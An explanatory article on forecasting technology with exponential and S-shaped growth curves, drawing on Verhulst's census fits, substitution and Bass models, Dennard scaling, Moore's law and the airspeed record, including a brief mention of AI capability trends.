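# Exponential and sigmoid curves in technology forecasting, and when to model the separate causes of growth

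## What are exponential and sigmoid growth, and what do forecasters use them for?

Forecasters often predict a technology's progress by plotting a measured quantity against time, such as the speed of computers or the number of homes with a telephone, then fitting a curve to the points and extending it into the future. This method is called trend extrapolation, and it doesn't model what causes the trend. Forecasters mostly use two kinds of curve. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, however far it extends. A sigmoid curve is any S-shaped curve, one that accelerates at first and then slows towards a ceiling.

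Early data can fit both an exponential and a sigmoid curve. The table below shows the population counts from the first six United States censuses alongside two fitted curves, an exponential and a logistic curve (the standard symmetric sigmoid) with its ceiling set at 200 million people. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst used these counts in 1845, and *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints them. Both fits use only the counts up to 1840.

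| Year | Census (millions) | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| 1800 | 5.31 | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| 1810 | 7.24 | 7.14 | 7.17 |
| 1820 | 9.64 | 9.58 | 9.63 |
| 1830 | 12.87 | 12.85 | 12.87 |
| 1840 | 17.06 | 17.24 | 17.11 |
| 1910 | 91.97 | 135 | 89 |
| 1990 | 248.7 | 1,415 | 181 |

Both curves fit each of the first six counts to within 1.5%. By 1910 the exponential forecast is about 1.5 times as large as the logistic one, and by 1990 it is nearly eight times as large. The logistic forecast is close for 1910 only because its ceiling was chosen with hindsight. A logistic with a ceiling of 100 million fits the same six counts just as closely but gives 66 million for 1910. By 1990 the country's population had passed the first curve's ceiling of 200 million too. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that three exact values would determine a logistic curve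 completely. Real counts are noisy, however, and the process behind them may not be logistic.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase per unit of time is proportional to its present size: dx/dt = r·x, where x is the quantity, t is time and r is the proportional growth rate. The solution is

x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

where x₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Setting x(t) equal to 2x₀ and solving for t gives the doubling time, ln 2/r, or roughly 0.69/r. The starting value drops out, so going from 1 to 2 takes exactly as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The exponential in the table has r = 0.0294 per year, which means growth of 3.0% a year and a doubling time of 23.6 years.

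Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + r·t. This is a straight line with slope r, so exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Forecasters like these charts because people judge straightness far better than the steepness of a rising curve. Verhulst made the same check by arithmetic, dividing each American population figure by the one from 25 years earlier and getting a ratio of about 2.1 every time.

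Forecasters often use exponential curves to warn that a trend cannot continue. *Performance and Scalability Models for a Hypergrowth e-Commerce Web Site* uses the doubling formula to calculate that the server capacity an online business needed was doubling every 5.6 months. A fully loaded database server cost tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the most lucrative sites of that kind earned in a year, so continuing the trend would have bankrupted the business. Thomas Malthus made the same kind of argument in 1798. He supposed that a population doubles every 25 years while its food supply grows by a fixed amount in each such period, and calculated that after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

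In a 1925 address that Shulman reprints in part, the statistician Udny Yule complained that this kind of argument "tells us very little". It shows that a population in a confined area will not keep growing exponentially, but not what path it will follow instead.

### The logistic curve

Verhulst had proposed such a path in 1838. He started from exponential growth and subtracted an unknown function of the population, to stand for the way crowding holds growth back. For that function he took the simplest candidate he could think of, a multiple of the population squared. In modern notation the result is the logistic equation:

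dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

Here K is the ceiling, the level that x approaches and does not pass. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unused. The symbol r now means the proportional growth rate at the very beginning, while x is tiny compared with K. The solution is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

Dividing the logistic equation by x gives the proportional growth rate at any moment, r(1 − x/K). This rate falls in a straight line as x rises, from 0.99r when x is 1% of the ceiling K to 0.9r at 10% and zero at the ceiling. Absolute growth, r·x·(1 − x/K), rises as long as the increase in x outweighs the fall in (1 − x/K), and it peaks at the inflection point, x = K/2. The proportional rate there is r/2, so when a logistic curve is steepest, its proportional growth rate has halved and its doubling time (at the current rate) is twice what it was at the start.

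Anyone who believes that a trend is logistic and has reached its inflection point should therefore be able to show that its percentage growth is about half what it was in the early years. If the doubling time has not lengthened at all, a logistic curve through the data must still be far below its ceiling. Yule concluded that a series whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be following a single logistic curve, because the percentage growth of a logistic falls continuously from the start.

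On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve starts as a nearly straight line and gradually levels off, so it doesn't look like an S. At the point where the curve has its inflection on a linear scale, its slope on the logarithmic scale is half the initial slope.

The American example shows why the test is hard to apply early on. The logistic in the table grows at 3.0% a year in 1790 and 2.8% in 1840. The growth rate between actual censuses varied by about that much from one decade to the next, so the slowdown can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. The curve doesn't reach its inflection point until 1917, at 100 million people, when its growth rate has fallen to 1.5%.

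Verhulst named the curve "logistique" in his 1845 memoir. He acknowledged there that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how growth slows and that he had picked the simplest. He also thought the data of his day were too poor for a proper test. According to Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, his work went unnoticed until the 1920s. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently arrived at the same equation in a 1920 paper on the population of the United States. They reasoned that growth should be proportional both to the current population and to the land's unused capacity to support more people. They also warned that fitting a curve to past counts, however closely, cannot by itself reveal the law that produced them.

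### Lopsided curves and accelerating ones

The logistic curve is symmetric, so the second half of the climb mirrors the first. Real growth need not be symmetric, and two other sigmoids relax this assumption. Crossley and Baker (2026), in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics*, compare all three as models of population growth and note that they are hard to tell apart early on.

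| Curve | x(t) | Proportional growth rate | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x₀·e^(rt) | r | none |
| Logistic | K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)) | r(1 − x/K) | K/2 |
| Gompertz | K·exp(ln(x₀/K)·e^(−rt)) | r·ln(K/x) | K/e, about 0.37K |
| Richards | K·(1 + ((K/x₀)^ν − 1)·e^(−νrt))^(−1/ν) | r(1 − (x/K)^ν) | K/(1 + ν)^(1/ν) |

The Gompertz curve is steepest early, at 37% of its ceiling, and then approaches the ceiling slowly. Benjamin Gompertz devised it in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) reports that forecasters used the curve from the 1920s to project railway traffic and the demand for cars.

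The Richards curve adds a shape parameter, ν, that moves the inflection point up or down. The curve is logistic when ν = 1 and approaches the Gompertz curve as ν approaches zero, provided r increases correspondingly.

The halving rule holds only for the logistic curve. A Gompertz curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling has lost more than three quarters of its initial proportional growth rate by the inflection point. A Richards curve with ν = 2 has lost only a third by then. With a larger ν the loss is even smaller, so growth can look almost exponential until shortly before it stops. A forecaster who applies the test therefore assumes something about the shape of the slowdown, as well as assuming that growth will slow.

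Growth can also be faster than exponential. In superexponential growth, the proportional rate rises over time, so doubling times shorten and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards. *What Next?*, an essay on research goals for computing, reports that the computing performance available at a given price doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. World population also grew at a rising rate for centuries. *Footprints to singularity* fits population from the year 1000 onwards with a curve whose growth rate increases, and reports that an ordinary exponential fits badly after 1500.

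### From populations to markets

The logistic moved into technology forecasting largely through the study of substitution, in which a new product takes over a job from an old one. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed that the new product's share of the market, f, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The equation then rearranges into a very handy form:

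f/(1 − f) = e^(r(t − h))

where h is the date at which the new product holds half the market. The left-hand side is the ratio of new to old, and it grows exponentially. Plotted on a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line, so a forecaster who has watched a product climb through its first few per cent can lay a ruler along the points and read off the date of any later share.

Fisher and Pry measured the speed of each substitution by its takeover time, the years a product needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market, which is about 4.4/r. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) reproduces their list of 17 cases. The takeover time was 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth in steelmaking, and 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. The cases fall close to a single curve when plotted on a common scale. The main outliers come from rubber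 during the Second World War, when a large effort went into speeding up the substitution. Some entries were forecasts, such as the 1981 midpoint for plastic replacing metal in cars, ten years after Fisher and Pry's paper appeared.

Peterka stresses that the model describes only market shares, which can change smoothly while the total size of the market fluctuates for unrelated reasons. The model also cannot predict the arrival of a new competitor, so a forecaster has to add it by hand.

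The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, deals with first purchases of new consumer goods. It divides the pull on people who have not yet bought into two parts. One, p, is constant and stands for advertising and private curiosity; the other grows with the fraction F who have already bought, and stands for imitation:

dF/dt = (p + q·F)·(1 − F)

If p is zero, this is the logistic equation. Later studies found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. With those values, sales of a typical product peak about six years after launch, when 46% of its eventual buyers have one. Companies use the model to plan for that peak, because a factory built on the assumption that early sales growth will continue stands idle soon after it.

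### Adoption and performance

Both of these models describe adoption, the spread of a technology among its users. Forecasters also draw S-curves of performance, such as how many calculations a chip makes per second or how much data can be sent for a dollar. The two kinds of curve look alike, but the ceiling is usually easier to estimate for adoption. A market share cannot exceed 100%, and before refrigerators go on sale, forecasters can estimate how many households might buy one. Performance may have a physical limit, but usually nobody knows what it is or whether another design could avoid it.

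One technology can follow both curves at once. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, treat adoption as an S-curve and performance as an exponential, and suggest that adoption takes off at about the time the new technology's performance catches up with the old technology's. They tested this on music and video by comparing how many albums or clips could be delivered per dollar over the internet and by post. Both cases supported the idea, but two cases are few and the dates are quite uncertain. If the link holds, steady exponential improvement in performance explains the sudden rise in adoption. Adoption later flattens because the market is filling up, so the flattening is not evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

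Researchers disagree about whether performance itself follows S-curves. Business scholars have drawn many S-curves for single components and product generations. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) reply that most of those studies cover short periods and that the flattening tends not to last. They argue that, over the long run, the best performance achieved so far in a whole field of technology rises exponentially, at a rate specific to that field. Their estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment to 228.8% for one kind of network software. Direct measurements of performance exist for only about 30 fields, and the rest of the 1,757 estimates come from patterns of citation among patents.

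AI performance is a current example of growth with no agreed ceiling. The evaluation group METR scores AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's was about four minutes. METR interprets the trend as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to the same data and puts its inflection point at 6 June 2025. However, the ceiling is one of three numbers estimated from that data, and there is no outside count to check it against, as there would be for adoption by households. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reproduced METR's chart from the public data in October 2026, still describes the rise as exponential.

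## Why does growth that looks exponential slow down?

Exponential growth lasts only as long as the conditions behind it stay the same. An online service whose users recruit their friends will grow exponentially while there are plenty of friends left to recruit and enough servers for everyone who joins. Growth slows when the service eventually runs short of one or the other.

### One constraint, then two

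Suppose only 100 million people could ever use a service, and each user invites others at a steady pace. Without that limit, the number of users would grow at a proportional rate r. Once x million people have joined, a fraction x/100 of the invitations go to existing users and add no one. The growth rate is therefore r(1 − x/100), which gives the logistic equation with K = 100. Any limited resource leads to the same equation if the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the resource already in use.

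Now add congestion. As the number of users rises, the service gets slower and a larger share of them leave each month. Suppose these departures take r·x/400 off the growth rate, so that congestion alone would stop growth at 400 million users. The two losses add up, giving a growth rate of

r(1 − x/K₁ − x/K₂)

with K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 400. This reaches zero at the joint ceiling,

x = 1/(1/K₁ + 1/K₂) = 1/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 80

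The service stops growing at 80 million users, below the lower of the two ceilings. At that size 80% of invitations fail, and departures offset the 20% that succeed. The curve is still logistic, so a forecaster can't tell from its shape how many constraints produced it. Each further constraint adds 1/K to the sum. Ten weak constraints that would each stop growth at 1,000 million users have a joint ceiling of 100 million. A forecaster who checks constraints one at a time and finds each of them far away can therefore badly overestimate how far growth will go.

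Constraints can also combine by multiplication. If a successful invitation needs both a person who has not joined and a free place on the network, the chances of finding each multiply, so the growth rate is r(1 − x/100)(1 − x/400). Growth then stops at 100 million.

In a strict bottleneck, only the scarcest input limits growth. Suppose every user needs a special device, and manufacturers have enough chips for 100 million devices and enough batteries for 400 million. Growth continues at its full rate until there are 100 million users, then stops abruptly because the chips have run out. The table gives the growth rate under each rule as a percentage of r.

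| Users (millions) | Losses add | Chances multiply | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 76% | 100% |
| 40 | 50% | 54% | 100% |
| 60 | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| 80 | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| 100 | shrinking | 0% | 0% |

The rules differ greatly in how much warning a forecaster gets. Suppose the service starts with 1 million users and at first doubles every year. If losses add, it has about 36 million users after six years, and its growth rate has fallen by 45%. Under a strict bottleneck, it has 64 million users after six years and is still doubling every year, but growth stops eight months later. The doubling time would not lengthen beforehand in that case, so the forecaster would have to count the chips to see the limit coming.

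The rules also differ on which changes would raise the ceiling. Under the bottleneck rule, doubling the supply of chips doubles the ceiling, but doubling the supply of batteries has no effect. If losses add, relaxing either constraint helps a little. For example, raising the congestion ceiling from 400 million to 800 million raises the joint ceiling from 80 million to 89 million. Most real cases probably fall in between, because a scarce input becomes more expensive before it runs out, and buyers start to use less of it or find substitutes.

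### Delays and moving ceilings

The logistic equation assumes that a constraint acts immediately. Often it acts late. Users may put up with a congested service for months before they leave, so that departures today depend on how crowded the service was some time ago. With a delay of τ, the equation becomes

dx/dt = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t − τ)/K)

If the delay is shorter than about half the initial doubling time, x still settles smoothly at K. If it is between that and about 2.3 doubling times, x overshoots the ceiling and oscillates before settling. With a longer delay, the oscillations never die away. Faster growth therefore makes the same delay more likely to cause overshoot. Overshoot also requires a reserve to draw on, such as groundwater or borrowed money. A quantity that overshoots can be above its sustainable level and still rising, so passing a supposed ceiling doesn't prove that the ceiling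 was wrong.

The ceiling can also rise, for example if the company adds servers or spends money on making the service useful to more people. Suppose investment raises the ceiling K at a proportional rate g that is lower than r. In the long run x grows at the same rate as K, so g = r(1 − x/K), and x settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of K. With r at 40% a year and g at 10%, the number of users settles at 75% of the ceiling and keeps growing by 10% a year. On a logarithmic scale the line bends and then becomes straight again, with a doubling time of 6.9 years instead of 1.7. If investment can raise the ceiling as fast as r, the ceiling does not limit long-run growth.

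### What holds technologies back

Whether a ceiling can move depends on what is causing it. For technologies there are roughly five kinds of cause:

- Physical limits, such as the lowest voltage at which a transistor switches reliably at room temperature. Spending cannot change these, although a different design can sometimes avoid them.
- Diminishing returns to research. Each further improvement of 1% takes more work than the one before.
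- The cost of the next step. Engineers may know exactly what to build and be unable to pay for it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* blames the prohibitive cost of scaling for a plateau in basic language models, and suggests that training models to reason step by step kept overall growth going.
- Scarce inputs, such as electricity, rare materials, skilled staff or, for AI, chips and training data. If supply takes years to expand, growth falls to the rate at which supply grows.
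- Lack of demand or permission. Customers may not want a better product enough to pay for it, and regulators may not allow it.

These constraints affect one another. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), a speech to chip engineers, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore estimated that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in 35 years. He credited this partly to a "fantastically elastic market", in which customers bought enormously more transistors as the price fell. The industry's revenue grew by about 14% a year over the same period. Strong demand brought in money for research, and the research lowered the price again.

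### The rising cost of steady progress

Economists have measured diminishing returns to research in some detail. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

One way to measure research effort is to divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth exponential, and hiring more would raise the growth rate.

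"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded rate of roughly 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed at about the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Productivity falls in every version of the calculation, but the size of the fall depends heavily on whose research spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's research is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 352-fold if only Intel and AMD are included.

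Bloom and colleagues found similar declines almost everywhere they looked. The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research spending.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21 years, or no decline |
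| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 years |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 years |

Research productivity did not always decline steadily. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. Productivity has also fallen when new products are counted. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has not risen, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

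A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore conceal a great deal of extra work. To estimate how much, Bloom and colleagues use an equation in which research gets harder as the technology improves:

growth rate of A = α·S·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly returns diminish. For A to grow steadily, S must grow at β times the growth rate of A. β is about 0.2 for chips, the lowest of the fields compared, and 3.4 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because chips improved so fast.

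Under the same equation, if research effort stays constant and growth starts at a rate g, the rate after t years is g/(1 + βgt). With the values for chips, growth without the extra researchers would have fallen from 35% a year in 1971 to about 9% in 2014, and transistor counts would have risen about a thousand-fold instead of three-million-fold. But growth would never reach zero, because the equation has no ceiling. Diminishing returns can therefore make growth slower than exponential without producing a sigmoid, and a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to such data would estimate a ceiling that does not exist.

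Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so it is not surprising that one more doubling takes many more people. The objection is fair, but it is more about the word than the measurements, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

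A more substantial disagreement is about why the return on research is falling. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the cause is the nature of ideas. Bloom and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including cuts to basic science and firms doing research mainly to defend their market position. If the cause is how research is organised, changing that could reverse some of the decline. But if the remaining problems are harder, growth will continue at its old rate only while research effort keeps rising, and effort cannot outgrow the rest of the economy indefinitely.

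### Why processor clock speeds levelled off

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes per second. For decades, clock speeds and transistor counts rose together, and many people treated them as one trend. Then clock speeds stopped rising, while transistor counts kept rising.

The link between them came from a set of rules now known as Dennard scaling. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower its voltages by the same factor. In practice κ was about 1.4 for each generation of chips. Four things change:

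- κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, or about twice as many.
- Each transistor switches κ times as fast, so the clock can run κ times as fast.
- Capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch has to move, falls to 1/κ of its old value.
- The square of the voltage falls to 1/κ².

The power a chip uses per unit of area is proportional to the product of all four:

κ² × κ × (1/κ) × (1/κ²) = 1

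For decades, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip and run them 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this as critical to the progress in chips over that period.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrink. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but a small current still leaks through below it. How sharply that leakage falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this behaviour "does not scale as desired", but leakage was then small enough to be mainly a problem in memory chips. Thirty years later it was a problem in processors too. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) gives figures that imply about a hundred times more leakage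 for every 0.16 volts taken off the threshold. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. Lowering only the main supply voltage would have made the transistors slower, so the supply voltage also stopped falling, at around one volt.

If the voltage doesn't fall, the last term in the product becomes 1, and power per unit of area doubles with each generation. It still rises by a factor of 1.4 if clock speed stays constant.

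Designers had also used up most of the spare cooling capacity. They had been doubling clock speeds in each generation, mainly by dividing the work into smaller steps, although Dennard's rule allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. Horowitz and colleagues report that this and similar improvements raised power per unit of area 30-fold, even while voltages were falling roughly on schedule. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a processor, according to the National Research Council, and by the early 2000s the fastest chips were close to that. The limit on heat had hardly slowed growth until then, so it behaved more like a strict bottleneck than like the gradually increasing brake in a logistic curve.

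Clock speeds levelled off at about 3 GHz (three billion steps a second) in 2004. *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Gropp, reproduces the chip industry's projections from the following years. In 2006 the industry's roadmap still projected that clock speeds would grow by almost 18% a year and reach 20 GHz by 2012. Later editions cut the growth rate to about 8% and then to 4.3%. The 2006 projection was right about how fast transistors could switch, but it left out the heat they would produce when packed into a processor.

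Transistor counts kept rising because they depend on how finely manufacturers can print a chip, and the heat problem did not limit that. A separate problem was that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick. A blog post, *Dennard scaling*, describes how manufacturers solved this in 2007 by redesigning the layer with materials such as hafnium oxide. They used the additional transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less power, if the software can divide the task between them. Designers also began switching off idle parts of the chip.

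Transistor density kept nearly doubling every two years, although Gropp points out that the original form of Moore's law, more transistors per chip at constant cost, had also stopped holding. Forecasts of clock speeds after 2004 based on transistor counts would have been far too high, but it would also have been wrong to infer from the stalled clock speeds that transistors had stopped shrinking.

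### A ceiling exists, but when does it bind?

Moore told engineers in 2003 that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever". A quantity that keeps doubling eventually passes any fixed number, so if it has a physical limit, its growth must slow before it reaches that limit.

A known upper bound sets the latest date by which exponential growth must end, and a rough estimate of the bound is often enough to calculate that date. If a quantity doubles every two years and the bound is 1,000 times its present level, exponential growth can continue for at most 20 years. If the bound is ten times higher, that adds fewer than seven years. But growth may stop sooner for another reason. Heat, for example, limited processor clocks to roughly a tenth of the speed their transistors could have supported.

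The bound may also apply to only one method. Moore once thought that chip features would never get much smaller than one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), about two wavelengths of visible light. When the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he revised this to a quarter of a micron, and by 2003 factories were mass-producing chips with a 0.09-micron process. He had also calculated that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work. By 2003 they were down to a couple of nanometres, because the chemical reaction that forms them lays the atoms down far more evenly than random placement would.

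In the same speech, Moore said that processor performance showed no sign of slowing. He named power and leakage as the coming problems and guessed that voltages could not go much below one volt, though he added that he had been wrong about many other limits. He was right about this one, and clock speeds stalled the following year.

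## How can a series of S-curves look like one exponential?

A field can keep growing long after each of its technologies has levelled off, if new ones arrive in time. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, while the computing speed that a given sum could buy kept rising. On a logarithmic chart of the whole field, the separate S-curves merge into a nearly straight line.

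### Ten times better every five years

Suppose a new technology arrives every five years, and each one eventually multiplies the field's performance by ten. Its contribution is a factor that starts near 1 and follows a logistic curve up to 10:

factor after a years = 1 + 9/(1 + e^(5 − a))

A technology adds only 6% to performance when it arrives. It has multiplied performance by 5.5 after five years and by 9.9 after ten, so it then has almost nothing left to add. By that time its successor is halfway up its own S-curve, and another technology has just arrived.

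The field as a whole improves tenfold every five years, which is about 58% a year (10^(1/5) = 1.585) or a doubling every 18 months. Annual growth varies between about 45% and 75% within each five-year cycle, but performance stays within 8% of a perfect exponential. Ordinary measurement error would hide the waves.

Now suppose the technology that arrives in year 20 is the last one. The table compares the two cases, starting from a performance of 1.

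| Year | Arrivals continue | Last arrival in year 20 | Annual growth over the previous five years, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 58 | 58% |
| 15 | 580 | 580 | 58% |
| 20 | 5,800 | 5,800 | 58% |
| 25 | 58,000 | 55,000 | 57% |
| 30 | 580,000 | 99,000 | 13% |
| 35 | 5,800,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The trend appears to continue for five years after the last technology arrives, because that technology is still climbing its S-curve. Growth then falls sharply, and by year 35 a forecast that extended the trend is almost 60 times too high.

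The example depends on gains that multiply. If each technology added a fixed amount of performance, the overall trend would be linear, and its percentage growth would fall every year. Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that gains in computing multiply because a better circuit design and a better processor layout each increase speed by some factor, regardless of the other. The arithmetic is similar when a new technology replaces an old one, if each technology's ceiling is ten times the last. Each replacement must then add more performance than all the earlier ones combined.

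### When the list of technologies is fixed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a theorem about multiplied S-curves in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which also fits a two-part version to AI data. They take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, space their inflection points evenly and multiply them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic curve, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. The product goes through three phases:

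- Up to x = 0, one gap before the first inflection point, f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). The theorem gives the level to within a factor of five.
- From there to the last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). It keeps rising, but its proportional growth rate falls steadily.
- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple.

When quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add. If a component grows at a rate of 1 when it is far below its ceiling, it grows at 1/2 at its inflection point and at zero once saturated. The product's growth rate is roughly the number of components that still have room to grow. With k components, it starts at k and drops by one each time a component levels off. With five well-spaced components, growth is at 90% of its initial rate at the first inflection point, 50% at the third and 10%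 at the fifth.

On a logarithmic chart this curve bends over gradually, so a forecaster has some warning. In the worked example, there was no warning until years after the last technology arrived. In the theorem, all k components are growing from the beginning, even those whose inflection points are far off, and no new ones are added. In the worked example, a technology contributes almost nothing before it arrives, and a new one starts growing whenever an old one levels off, so about the same number are growing at any time.

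The theorem assumes a finite list of components, so it can't show that growth in a real field will stop. Ge and colleagues say that exponential progress ends in their model if breakthroughs end, and that judging whether another breakthrough is coming requires knowledge of the field. They also say the result depends critically on components multiplying, an assumption that still needs testing.

### The airspeed record

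The official airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston engine and propeller | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,332 |
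| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | The same | 3,530 |

Between 1913 and 1965 the air speed record rose 16-fold, or 5.6% a year on average. It was about 20% above that trend in 1931, when propeller aircraft were improving quickly, and a third below it in 1955, just before the Fairey Delta 2 broke the record. The record has not changed since 1976, but extending the trend from 1965 would put it at about 94,000 km/h in 2026, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

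The rise can also be described as two straight lines, as it is in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by the research group AI Impacts. The record rose by an average of 16 mph (26 km/h) a year until just before the Fairey Delta 2's record flight, and by 129 mph (208 km/h) a year from then until 1965. That flight alone raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Neither the exponential nor the straight lines would have helped a forecaster predict that the rise would stop.

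The speed of propeller aircraft levelled off because the blade tips move faster than the aircraft and so reach the speed of sound first. At that speed, drag rises steeply and the propeller loses thrust. A Messerschmitt set the speed record for piston-engined aircraft in 1939, and the record stood for 30 years. In 2017 a modified P-51 fighter flew only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt had.

A turbojet avoids the problem by compressing air inside the engine, burning fuel in it and pushing the exhaust out of the back. But heat becomes a problem at high speed. Before any fuel burns, the incoming air heats up as it slows down, reaching about 420°C at the SR-71's record speed and about 640°C at Mach 4, four times the speed of sound. The compressor has to withstand this heat.

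Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, attributes the plateau to ramjets reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the air. But the SR-71 had turbojets that, at high speed, sent part of the air around the core, and the Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, had already reached about 4,600 km/h in the 1950s, so the limit applied to only one kind of engine. *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the SR-71's airframe could also have flown faster, and discusses fitting new engines to take it beyond its known top speed.

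Other vehicles have gone much faster. The X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which burned fuel in a supersonic airflow, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Both launched in mid-air from a carrier aircraft, so neither counts towards a record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power.

Astral Codex Ten's second reason, a lack of economic or regulatory will to build anything better, explains more of the 50-year gap. At a given altitude, the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Few customers wanted aircraft that needed so much more power. Satellites could photograph the same territory as the SR-71 without risking a pilot. The US Air Force retired the plane in 1989, brought it back, and retired it for good in 1998.

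A plateau caused by lack of demand can end when demand returns. The last SR-71 flight was by NASA in October 1999. *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) relays reports that NASA had moved the plane used for that flight from outdoor display into a hangar for inspection and was exploring whether it could fly again. NASA has not confirmed this. The new experimental aircraft it announced on 4 November 2026 is subsonic (Aviation Week, *NASA Announces X-70 Program, Promises More Coming*, 2026).

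### Do new paradigms keep coming?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. He uses "paradigm" for a general method of making progress, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. He argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve and that another takes over as it nears its limit, so the field as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

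His data are the speeds, in instructions per second per $1,000 of price, of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. They cover five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar grew faster than exponentially, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

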